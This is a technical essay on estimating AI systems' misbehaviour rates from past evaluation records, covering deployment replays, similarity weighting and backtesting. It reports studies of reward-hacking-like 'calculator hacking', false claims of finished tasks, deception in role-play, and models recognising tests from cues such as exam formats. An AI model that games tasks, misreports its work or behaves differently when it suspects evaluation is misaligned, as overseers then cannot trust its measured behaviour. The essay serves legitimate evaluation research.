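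Williams and colleagues stress the behaviours that changed most. Where the rate moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replay was closer than the baseline in 8 of 11 cases, against 3 of 9 for the rest. This comparison favours the replay because it groups the behaviours by how wrong the baseline turned out to be, which a developer does not know before a release. A developer does have the forecasts by then, and among the eight behaviours whose forecast differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was closer for four and the baseline for four.

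Results for the earlier releases were just as uneven. Of the nine kinds of disallowed content, the replay came closer than the old rate on eight for GPT-5.1, three for GPT-5.2 and seven for GPT-5.4. The total of 18 out of 27 suggests that the replay provides some information beyond the old rates but not a reliable advantage.

Two corrections also affected the results. After seeing the outcomes, the team found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the old rates look worse than they were and given p = 0.20. They also fixed an error in the rate estimates from the Challenging Prompts. The replay still beat those estimates for six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the results.

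### How much of the error came from the task mix

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. A forecast that reused GPT-5.2's rate would have been off by a factor of 3.2.

To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own deployment as well. Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for its rate on openings from GPT-5.2 conversations, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ for its rate on openings from its own conversations, and $r(5.4)$ for its rate in real use. Then

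$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first ratio on the right compares the same model's behaviour on two sets of openings in the same replay environment, so it measures the error from using the old openings. The second ratio compares replayed and real behaviour on openings from the same deployment, so it measures how faithful the replay is.

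The largest errors came mostly from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking error, so even ideal weights on the old openings would have left that forecast badly wrong. The team suspects the main cause was that the replays ran the model on different software from the live product, a difference they have since fixed.

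A factor of 2.5 is still worth correcting. In the running example, the shift in task mix raises the failure rate by a factor of 2.2, from 2.5 to 5.5 per cent. But weights could not have removed the whole factor of 2.5, because some of the difference between the two sets of openings is chance. The forecast for extremism was 1.3 per 100,000, or two or three cases in the roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2.

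In a long conversation, the opening includes the old model's earlier replies as well as the user's task. Openings from GPT-5.4's deployment therefore differ partly because GPT-5.4 wrote half the messages in them. Weights based only on the users' messages would not account for this difference.

OpenAI's later work suggests that the balance between error from the environment and error from an outdated task mix is changing. In April, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases" in the estimates. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that replays of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations differed from real use by a median factor of only 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. Chance could explain most of the gaps for disallowed content, but not several of the gaps for misalignment. As the environment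 improves, the outdated task mix will account for more of the remaining error, and similarity weights will become more useful.

In the same system card, OpenAI compared replays of the new and old models on the same openings, rather than comparing a replay of the new model with real use of the old one. Any distortion that affects both replays equally then cancels. OpenAI also found that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the pipeline too much in the meantime. A developer who wants to test forecasts later should keep the old graders and software in working order.

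### Variation while the model stays the same

Williams and colleagues came to doubt their choice of long periods for the openings after comparing weekly rates within each deployment with the changes from one deployment to the next. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more within a deployment than they changed at the next release. The change between releases was larger only for the behaviours that varied most, roughly the top quarter.

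This seems to support using the latest conversations, but it does not show that the task mix was responsible. OpenAI updated the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) and made other adjustments during each deployment, so behaviour on the same task may have changed too.

Chance may also account for much of the weekly variation. The team sampled about 200,000 conversations from the first GPT-5 deployment, which lasted 14 weeks. If the weekly figures come from that sample, each week has about 14,000 conversations, and a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear once or twice a week. If the count goes from one to three, the rate appears to triple. Leaving out weeks with small samples, as the team did, does not solve this.

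The study could not test whether openings from the same season a year earlier would work better than the latest ones, because the GPT-5 series had been in use for less than eight months when the data ended.

### Public conversations from 2023 and 2024

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested how well public ones would work instead. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Averaged over GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

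The difference between 2.44 and 1.75 is the best available indication of how much an old task mix reduces the accuracy of the estimate. However, it does not isolate the effect of age, because WildChat users volunteered to publish their conversations in exchange for free access and may have avoided sensitive subjects.

In a companion analysis, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used public WildChat conversations to forecast how often 19 behaviours occurred in real use of five OpenAI models. Of the forecasts, 95 per cent were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They also ranked the models by how often each behaviour occurred, once with WildChat and once with real use. The rank correlation averaged 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

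The old conversations could also elicit new behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, long after users had written the WildChat prompts, yet GPT-5.1 did it about as often on those prompts as in real use. Reweighting the original WildChat replies could not have revealed it, because the older models that wrote them did not do it.

The forecasts were much worse for the six behaviours most closely tied to agent tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. Two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent contained only a greeting.

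Similarity weights might help with some of this. If OpenAI published the current shares of broad kinds of use, outside researchers could weight the WildChat replays to match without seeing private conversations. Greetings could then count for less and long conversations for more. But weights could not supply the long tool-using tasks that WildChat lacks. This failure of overlap affects the behaviours with the largest errors.

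Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, a tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of those models were almost the same (correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure ordinary failures such as invented facts. A ranking of models can therefore hold across very different tasks even when the rates of misalignment do not.

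### Records from tests and records from real use

Many evaluation records come from tests instead of real use, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 might recognise one. A separate copy of the model classified whole conversations as tests or real use, and monitors searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was aware of being tested.

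| Measure | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning concerns grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

Replays looked much like real use, but the separate copy recognised nearly every conventional test. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

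A developer who pools test and deployment records should treat the origin of a record as part of its setting. A test prompt and a user's request may have similar embeddings because they concern the same subject, but if the model can recognise the test from its format, the test record may be weak evidence of how the model behaves with users. Similarity weighting cannot correct for this if every record comes from a recognisable test.

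Replays of agent tasks are harder to make realistic, because the model's next step depends on files and network services that have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also risk the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. In one test, a judge saw a real and a replayed continuation of the same programming task and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra information, the judge mistook the replay for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give, when the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood then, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

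That realism has not fully carried over to newer models. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a replay of 54,218 programming tasks from the company's staff, in which the judge mistook the replay for the real continuation 42.6 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of the replays, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. Those conversations came from several models, so the difference could mean that the replay was less realistic or that Astra comments on tests more often wherever it runs. Comparing Astra's rate in its own later conversations with its rate in replays of them would separate these explanations.

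Realism does not always reduce such remarks. In an online discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one commenter noted that the remarks often follow a tool error or an unexpected file change, both of which also happen in real use. This may be why the rates in the table are slightly lower for replays than for real use.

### Nearly three years in two mines

The OpenAI study covers less than eight months. The best evidence over a longer period comes from a very different system. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to locate a person in a mine from the magnetic field that a smartphone measures. They worked in two German mines and returned to one of them 34 months later.

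They first examined how well ordinary testing predicts performance in use. In the mine they later revisited, they trained the same 112 model designs three times, each time holding out different data for testing. They scored each model by precision, the share of its predictions for a location that are correct, averaged over all locations.

| Held-out data | Median precision |
|---|---|
| Random part of the same recordings | 0.99 |
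| Recordings from an unseen phone | 0.80 |
| Recordings from an unseen person and phone | 0.53 |

The random split overstated a design's precision by a median of 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 for a new person. It was also almost useless for choosing a design, because its ranking had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the rankings from the harder tests. That correlation came entirely from 16 designs that failed on every test. Without them it was about zero, while the rankings from the two harder tests still had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.

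Much of the problem came from near-duplicates. The models classified short stretches of recording, and in the most extreme setting neighbouring stretches shared 99.86 per cent of their data. A random split puts one stretch in the training set and its near-copy in the test set.

Evaluation records contain near-duplicates, such as retries of a request or successive messages in one conversation. If a developer tunes a kernel by hiding records at random, many hidden records will have a near-copy among the rest. A very narrow bandwidth will then look accurate, even though it does badly on new tasks. Hiding all the records from a conversation, user or period together avoids this.

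The return visit also shows how easily one can mistake a change in the tasks for a change in the system. With the best kind of input, median precision on the unseen person was 0.66 in the original campaign. It was 0.19 when the same models were tested 34 months later with a newer phone and a person whose recordings they had not trained on. But 53 of the original 95 location classes were no longer accessible, and each counted as zero. Precision on the remaining 42 was 0.42, so about half of the apparent 47-point fall came from the missing classes. The rest may reflect changes in the magnetic field, the new phone, or markers that the team could not put back in exactly the same places.

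The return visit had only one phone, one person and two walks, and a model that reads magnetic fields has little in common with a chatbot. The numbers do not apply to language models, but random splits mislead in the same way for both.

### A direct test of similarity weights

Neither study tried similarity weights. Williams and colleagues' closest proposal is for very rare behaviours, which uniform sampling is bad at finding. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Because the developer sets the sampling rates, it knows the correct weights exactly.

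Replaying more of the conversations likely to produce a rare behaviour could make the estimate of its rate much more precise. Suppose the behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, and a developer can identify the 1 per cent of conversations that produce 90 per cent of the cases. With 200,000 uniform replays, the standard error is 22 per cent of the rate. If half of the replays come from the risky 1 per cent, the standard error falls to about 10 per cent, which would otherwise take more than 900,000 uniform replays. This method does not update the task mix, so the estimate still reflects the tasks in the recorded conversations.

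To test whether similarity weights can do that, OpenAI could reuse data it already has:

1. Take GPT-5.4's graded replies to openings from GPT-5.2 conversations.
2. Weight each reply by how closely its opening resembles a sample of openings from GPT-5.4's own deployment, without using any grades from that sample.
3. Compare the weighted rate for each behaviour with GPT-5.4's actual rate on its own openings, in the same replay environment.
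4. Do the same for the plain average of all the old replies and for the average of those from the latest weeks.

The same model writes all the replies in the same environment, so neither a change in behaviour nor a poor simulation can affect the comparison. Any remaining difference comes from the openings or from chance. If similarity weights cannot beat both averages under these conditions, they are unlikely to help with real forecasts. If they can, the next step is to repeat the test using only openings available before the release, since a developer making a forecast will have none from the new deployment.

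The test would work best for fairly common behaviours. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, 200,000 replays contain about 20 cases. If uneven weights reduce the effective number of cases to 10, the standard error is 32 per cent of the rate, which is too large to detect a modest improvement. Fabricated facts are a better choice because GPT-5.4 produced them at a rate of about 127 per 100,000 on GPT-5.2's openings. The same number of replays would therefore contain about 250 cases. Even if uneven weights halved the effective number, the standard error would be about 9 per cent of the rate.

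## When behaviour on the same task has changed

In the test proposed above, one model writes every reply, so its behaviour cannot change between the old openings and the new ones. Developers can rarely assume this, because they keep updating their systems. Suppose an update cuts the failure rate on agent tasks in the running example from 10 to 3 per cent. The true failure rate for present use is then $0.3\times 1+0.3\times 4+0.4\times 3=2.7$ per cent. The weighted estimate is still 5.5 per cent, because every record behind it predates the update. The full-history average, at 2.5 per cent, is close to the true rate.

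Weighting therefore gives a worse estimate here than the full-history average, which is close only by luck. The new task mix raises the failure rate by 3 points and the update lowers it by 2.8. The full-history average ignores both effects, which nearly cancel, while weighting corrects only for the mix. If $M$ is the effect of the mix and $B$ the effect of the change in behaviour, the weighted estimate is off by $|B|$ and the full-history average by $|M+B|$. With $M=3$, weighting does worse whenever the update lowers the overall failure rate by more than 1.5 points, which in this example means an agent failure rate below 6.25 per cent. If the update had instead doubled the agent failure rate to 20 per cent, the weighted estimate would be 4 points too low and the full-history average 7 points too low.

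Offsetting changes are plausible, since developers improve their systems and users may respond by bringing harder tasks. The usual diagnostics do not detect them. The standard error is still 1.27 points and Kish's effective sample size is still 459, because both depend only on the old records and their weights.

### Two worlds with the same data

Better weighting cannot correct for a change in behaviour on the same task. Suppose two cases have the same old records and the same present prompts, but agent tasks still fail 10 per cent of the time in one and now fail 3 per cent of the time in the other. A method that uses only the old records and the present prompts must give the same estimate in both cases, although the true overall failure rates are 5.5 and 2.7 per cent. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 4.1 per cent, which is wrong by 1.4 points in either case.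 A larger archive or a better embedding would not help, because the cases differ only in outcomes that nobody has graded. If the agent failure rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the overall rate could be anything from 1.5 to 41.5 per cent.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the ATC method described earlier, proves a general version of this result. Without restrictions on the classifier, old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs determine its new accuracy only if an assumption about the shift fixes how likely each outcome is for each input. The paper also shows that two common assumptions can give different accuracy estimates from the same data.

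In the running example, assuming that the system behaves as before on each type of task gives a failure rate of 5.5 per cent. Label shift instead assumes that the mix of tasks among failures stays the same, as does the mix among successes, and only the overall failure rate changes. Among the old failures, 28 per cent were short questions, 32 per cent coding help and 40 per cent agent tasks. The present mix of all tasks is almost the same, at 30, 30 and 40 per cent, so under label shift the best-fitting failure rate is about 96 per cent. That figure is implausible, but we can reject it only because we know something about how the system works, since the data don't rule it out.

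A developer can also make the weaker assumption that each type's failure rate has stayed roughly the same. If there is good reason to think that none has moved by more than 2 percentage points, the change in behaviour can bias the weighted estimate by at most 2 points.

### What changes besides the tasks

A new model version is the most obvious cause, and customers do not always hear about it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers change model weights, safety policies and serving software while customers' programs keep calling the same address. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes several cases. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that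 the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

A model's behaviour can change even when the evaluator requests a fixed version. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers from one such version in June and August. One component of bias had halved while a related one had stayed exactly the same, and the model had begun to refuse two veterinary questions. A single summary score might not have shown any of these changes.

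Behaviour can also change when system prompts or product settings change. In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, led to six weeks of complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model weights had not changed. One change lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. Another told the model to be less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, this instruction made the model's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. Each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. If evaluation records gave only the model's name, those from before and after these changes would look interchangeable.

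Users also adapt, as Anthropic's comparison of newer and more experienced users suggested. Some of this shows in the text of their requests, for example when they learn to split a long job into steps, and weighting by task can then account for it as a change in the mix of tasks. But if users learn to attach the right files or to correct the system halfway through, the opening request may look the same while the failure rate falls.

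Finally, the grader can change while the system does not. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same protocol eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, with GPT-4o as the evaluator. The main effect averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The paper attributes this to a silent update of GPT-4o, but that is an inference, and a software fault could also produce eight exact zeros. Unlike the other causes, a changed grader is easy to correct for if the developer has kept the system's old responses, because the current grader can grade them again.

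### Prompts that look like tests

A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, and the previous section showed how easily a model can recognise one. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tried to measure the effect on behaviour by rewriting test prompts to look like real use:

1. They took 371 role-play scenarios that tempt a character to lie, such as an employee who must explain a missed deadline.
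2. A linear probe, which computes a score from the internal activity of the model Llama 3.3 70B, rated how much each prompt resembled real use.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven more natural versions of each prompt, and the team kept the one with the highest score, or the original if no version scored higher.
4. Six models answered the original and the chosen prompts, and language models judged each answer honest, deceptive or a refusal.

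The table shows the percentage of answers in each category before and after rewriting.

| Model | Deceptive | Honest | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 → 55 | 6 → 22 | 0 → 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 → 55 | 6 → 19 | 3 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55 → 26 | 6 → 38 | 38 → 36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63 → 40 | 15 → 20 | 22 → 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92 → 70 | 6 → 13 | 2 → 17 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78 → 76 | 13 → 15 | 8 → 10 |

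Deception fell by 25 points on average, and only the smallest model showed no significant change. This change is in the opposite direction to the usual worry, which is that models behave better when they recognise a test.

However, the rewriting changed the task as well as its style. In one original prompt, the model must play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague, and another colleague then asks a question. In the rewritten version, a user who wants a promotion asks how to reinforce a bad impression of a rival. A model that plays a liar when told to may still decline to help a real person lie, whether or not it suspects a test. Xiong and colleagues checked all the rewrites by hand and judged that they kept the original intent, but a rewrite can keep the intent and still change the model's role.

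The probe scores also cast doubt on test recognition as an explanation. Only 26 per cent of the rewritten prompts passed the threshold for resembling real use, compared with 15 per cent of the originals, so by this measure most of the rewrites still looked like tests. Deceptive answers did tend to fall more on prompts whose scores rose more, but turning a role-play into a request for advice could affect both the score and the rate of deception. Rewriting role-plays as advice requests that still look like tests would help to show whether the fall came from the change of task or from test recognition.

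The result matters for similarity weighting under either explanation. The two versions of a prompt contain nearly the same facts, so an embedding may well place them close together, yet Llama's deception rate differed between them by 39 points. A developer who uses role-play tests to estimate how often a model deceives real users could therefore be very wrong, even if the test prompts closely match the real ones.

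### Records graded because something went wrong

Old records can also mislead when the system has not changed. If staff mainly grade conversations that users have complained about, the records contain too many failures of every type. Suppose failed tasks in the running example were three times as likely as successful ones to be graded. The failure rate among graded agent tasks would then be 25 per cent instead of 10, and the weighted estimate would be 14.2 per cent instead of 5.5.

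Statisticians call this problem selective labels. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study it together with a shift in task mix. Let $q(x)$ be the mix of all old tasks, graded or not, and $e(x)$ the chance that a task of kind $x$ received a grade. Each graded record then needs a weight proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\cdot\frac{1}{e(x)}.$$

The similarity weights used so far already include the second factor, because they compare present tasks only with graded records, whose distribution is proportional to $q(x)\,e(x)$. Grading more agent tasks than short questions therefore doesn't bias the estimate. The estimate is biased if, among tasks with the same $x$, failures are more likely to be graded than successes.

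Ulichney and Coston assume constant behaviour and a density ratio with an upper limit. They also need two assumptions about grading. Every kind of old task must have had some chance of being graded, and among old tasks with the same features, that chance must not depend on the outcome. Grading in response to complaints violates the second grading assumption almost by definition. Neither that assumption nor constant behaviour can be tested directly with the old records and ungraded present tasks.

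They tested a doubly robust estimator, similar to the regression-based bias correction described earlier, on data from intensive care units, where a test result exists only if a doctor ordered the test. With real patient data but simulated outcomes, it had the least bias in three hospitals whose patients differed from those in the original hospital. In other simulations, an unrecorded factor affected both the outcome and the chance of observing it. All the estimators, including theirs, became more biased as that factor grew stronger. The estimators also became more biased when outcomes changed for patients with the same features.

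The simplest remedy is to record why each case was chosen for grading and to grade a random sample of the rest. Suppose users flagged 400 of 10,000 old conversations, and staff graded all of those and a random 2 per cent of the others. They found 240 failures among the flagged conversations and 6 among the 192 others. Pooling the grades would give a failure rate of 42 per cent. Counting each unflagged failure 50 times, because staff graded one in 50 of those conversations, gives $(240+6\times 50)/10{,}000=5.4$ per cent. If staff had graded only the flagged conversations, no weighting could have recovered the number of failures among the rest.

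### Adding the version and the response to the distance

One reply is that the distance measure left out relevant features of the task. Whether a change counts as a shift in the mix of tasks or a change in behaviour depends on how the records describe a task. If the description includes the model version, the system prompt and the tools, an update to any of them makes present tasks less similar to old ones, so the old records get less weight.

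Matching on version leaves few records, and none immediately after an update. A strict match turns similarity weighting into a recent-window average that starts at the update. A developer who allows partial matches must decide how much a record from the previous version should count, which again requires an assumption about how much behaviour has changed. The distance also cannot include an unannounced change, although giving old records less weight offers some protection.

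Including the system's response in the similarity comparison helps more. Suppose an update makes a system refuse more often. This is a change in behaviour if records are compared by prompt alone, but if responses are included, it only makes refusals more common, and the old records show how graders treated such refusals. The method then assumes that the same response to the same prompt gets the same grade, which is much safer than assuming that the system still responds in the same way. But it only helps if similar responses tend to get the same grade and the new responses resemble some old ones.

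### Rerunning old prompts

Another option is to replay old prompts through the present system, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation, and weight the results to match the present mix of conversations. Replay is most useful before a release, when no real conversations with the new version exist. After the release, grading a replayed conversation generally takes as much work as grading a real one, and real conversations already have the right tasks and setting.

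Comparing versions on a fixed set of prompts can also warn that something has changed. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests on which the type of outcome (such as answering, declining or escalating to a person) differs between consecutive versions:

$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr\big[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\big],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the outcome type under version $t$. It recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh one, since a fixed set cannot follow the changing task mix.

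This statistic can mislead when outcomes are partly random. Suppose every agent task has a 10 per cent chance of failing on each run. Two runs of the same version then disagree on 18 per cent of tasks. If an update cuts the chance of failure to 3 per cent, the old and new versions disagree on only 12.4 per cent, so the measure falls even though behaviour has changed a lot. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found variation between runs in real models, with the same version disagreeing with itself 2.8 per cent of the time in one case and 7.0 per cent in another. A developer interested in the failure rate should compare the two versions' failure rates directly.

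### Correcting the estimate with fresh grades

Without a further assumption, only new outcomes can show whether behaviour on the same task has changed, so the remaining option is to grade a small random sample of present tasks. Even a few new results can improve an estimate a lot. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the benchmark scores of newly released models, the median error fell from 9.2 points with one score from the new model to 2.6 with ten. Part of that fall is automatic, because their median includes the known scores and counts each as an error of zero.

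*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that makes the same kind of correction as AIPW, described earlier. Here the predictions $\hat m$ come from the old records, and the correction adds the average of $y-\hat m$ over the $g$ freshly graded tasks to the weighted estimate. For example, suppose 100 fresh grades happen to cover 24 short questions, 28 coding tasks and 48 agent tasks, with 4 failures. The old rates predict 6.16 per cent failures for that sample, 2.16 points more than the 4 per cent observed. Subtracting 2.16 points from the weighted estimate of 5.5 per cent gives 3.3 per cent, against a true rate of 2.7.

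The correction removes the bias whatever the update did, but the corrected estimate may be no more precise than the average of the fresh grades alone. With plenty of ungraded tasks, it is more precise only if $y-\hat m$ varies less than $y$, which means that actual failure rates must rise, on average, by more than half a point for each point of increase in the predicted rates. If behaviour has not changed, they rise by a full point. After the update they rise by only 0.15 points, because the predictions from the old records are still by far the highest for agent tasks.

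Even without an update, the standard error falls only from 2.28 to 2.25 points, because task type explains about 3 per cent of the variation in whether a particular task fails. The full correction protects against changed behaviour, but it loses nearly all the precision the old records could add.

A common refinement multiplies the predictions by a factor $\lambda$, which plays the same role as the coefficient in LACE. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, but the developer has to estimate the best $\lambda$ from the same few grades. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, an estimated $\lambda$ helps only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds $1/\sqrt{g-2}$, or about 0.10 with 100 grades. In the running example, the correlation is 0.17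 if behaviour has not changed and 0.04 after the update. With the weaker correlation, the developer would need about 770 grades before the predictions helped, though this is only a rough guide because failures are not normally distributed.

An automatic judge that reads the present responses can do much better. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of successes. With 10,000 judged responses and 100 fresh grades, using its verdicts in place of $\hat m$ gives a standard error of 1.24 points after the update, compared with 1.62 for the fresh grades alone. However, *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) cites a result by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the grades.

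### Accepting some bias

A developer may prefer to keep some of the old records' precision at the risk of some bias. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, analyse averages of this kind. If the weighted estimate has bias $b$ and standard error $\sigma_w$, and an independent fresh sample has standard error $\sigma_f$, the best share for the weighted estimate is

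$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{b^2+\sigma_f^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

The bias is unknown, so their simplest method replaces it with the gap between the two estimates. That gap is noisy. With 100 grades collected after the update, a standard test at the 5 per cent level would detect the change only about one time in four.

The table compares the options by root mean squared error, in percentage points. The figures for the average in the fourth row assume normally distributed errors with known variances.

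| Estimate | Behaviour unchanged | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted estimate from old records | 1.27 | 3.08 |
| 100 fresh grades alone | 2.28 | 1.62 |
| Weighted estimate with full correction | 2.25 | 1.66 |
| Average with a share based on the gap | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| 100 fresh grades with the automatic judge | 1.45 | 1.24 |
| 100 fresh grades on agent tasks, old records for the rest | 1.27 | 0.81 |

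If behaviour has not changed, the average in the fourth row is much more accurate than the fresh grades alone. If behaviour has changed, the average is no less accurate in this example, but that result depends on the size of the change. In an example from Oberst and colleagues, the method helps as long as the bias is below about two standard errors of the unbiased estimate. In the running example the bias is 1.7 standard errors. With 400 fresh grades it would be 3.5, and the average would be slightly less accurate than the fresh grades alone. Oberst and colleagues explain that no combination can beat the unbiased estimate at every level of bias.

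The estimate in the last row depends on knowing which tasks the update affected. If the developer changed only the tools for agent tasks, the old records for short questions and coding help still apply, and all the new grades can go to agent tasks. That judgement about the update could be wrong. But even if the failure rate on coding help had also risen, from 4 to 7 per cent, the error would be about 1.2 points, still less than the error from spreading 100 new grades over all tasks.

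## Testing the estimator on past releases and stating its uncertainty

The errors in the last table are exact only because the running example fixes the true failure rates. A developer does not know those rates, but can use a backtest to find out how wrong each estimate would have been in the past.

### A backtest step by step

For a system with several past releases, a backtest of similarity weights could go as follows:

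1. Pick a past date, such as a release day, and keep only the records whose grades existed by then. If staff graded a February conversation in April, leave it out of an estimate for March.
2. Use only features, task categories and embedding models that were available on that date.
3. Choose the bandwidth (or $k$) and the length of the recent window by running the same test on still earlier dates.
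4. Take a sample of ungraded tasks. To test an estimate of current behaviour, draw them from the weeks after the date. To test a forecast, draw them from the weeks before it.
5. Compute the weighted estimate, the full-history average and the recent-window average, with an interval for each, and save them all.
6. Reveal the grades for a random sample of tasks from the weeks after the date, and record how far off each estimate was.
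7. Move to the next date and repeat.

Step 2 is easy to overlook. An embedding model trained in 2026 may have learned about products that did not exist in 2024, so it could separate tasks in ways that were impossible then. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) applies the same condition to search systems, requiring that the documents, the model and any stored memory were all available at the past date.

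No published study appears to have run this whole procedure on AI evaluation records, though its parts are known, such as the rolling dates of economic backtests and the frozen forecasts that OpenAI made for GPT-5.4. The closest study is *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (2026), which evaluates later models using 25 to 27 earlier ones, weighted according to the target. But it weights models instead of tasks, and it uses the same pool of earlier models for every target. Some of its dates are also approximate. If a provider updates a model without renaming it, the study still uses the date the model first became publicly available, so an "earlier" record may come from a later version.

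The revealed grades are a sample, so a test on one date can favour the worse estimate by chance. Suppose the weighted estimate in the running example is exactly right at 5.5 per cent and the full-history average is 2.5 per cent. With 400 revealed grades, the full-history average would still be closer to the rate in those grades about 7 per cent of the time. This would happen much more often if the two estimates were only one percentage point apart.

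### How the two baselines compare on AI records

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran a backtest without similarity weights. They tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated tasks, such as answering questions about news articles and classifying patents, and predicted each model's score in the next year or month from its earlier scores. They also used published results for 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that adds new problems every month. The table shows the average error in percentage points. Exponential smoothing gives older periods steadily less weight, and Chronos-2 is a general-purpose forecasting model.

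| Method | 12 datasets, next year | 12 datasets, next month | LiveCodeBench, next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-history average | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest period only | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

The full-history average was the worst method in every column, so beating it is weak evidence for similarity weights. They should also have to beat a well-chosen recent average. A single month is often too noisy to serve as that average, which is probably why smoothing over several months did better on the 12 datasets.

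The full-history average could also preserve an outdated ranking. On one dataset of scientific papers, it ranked Llama 3.1 70B first in all 11 test years, although a version of Qwen3 32B was the best model in 10 of them.

These are the dates of the tasks, not the models' answers. Each model stayed the same, so the errors come from changes in the tasks and don't show the effect of updating a system. In deployment, updates would make recent records even more useful by comparison, but older records could be more useful if earlier conditions returned.

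### Thousands of records but few regimes

Thomas and colleagues also found that errors for different models tend to go in the same direction in the same month. Using only the latest month gave an average error 19.8 per cent lower than using the full-history average, but only 3.3 per cent lower after they removed the part of the error that all 19 models shared. Testing a forecasting method on 19 models in one month therefore provides much less evidence than 19 independent tests would.

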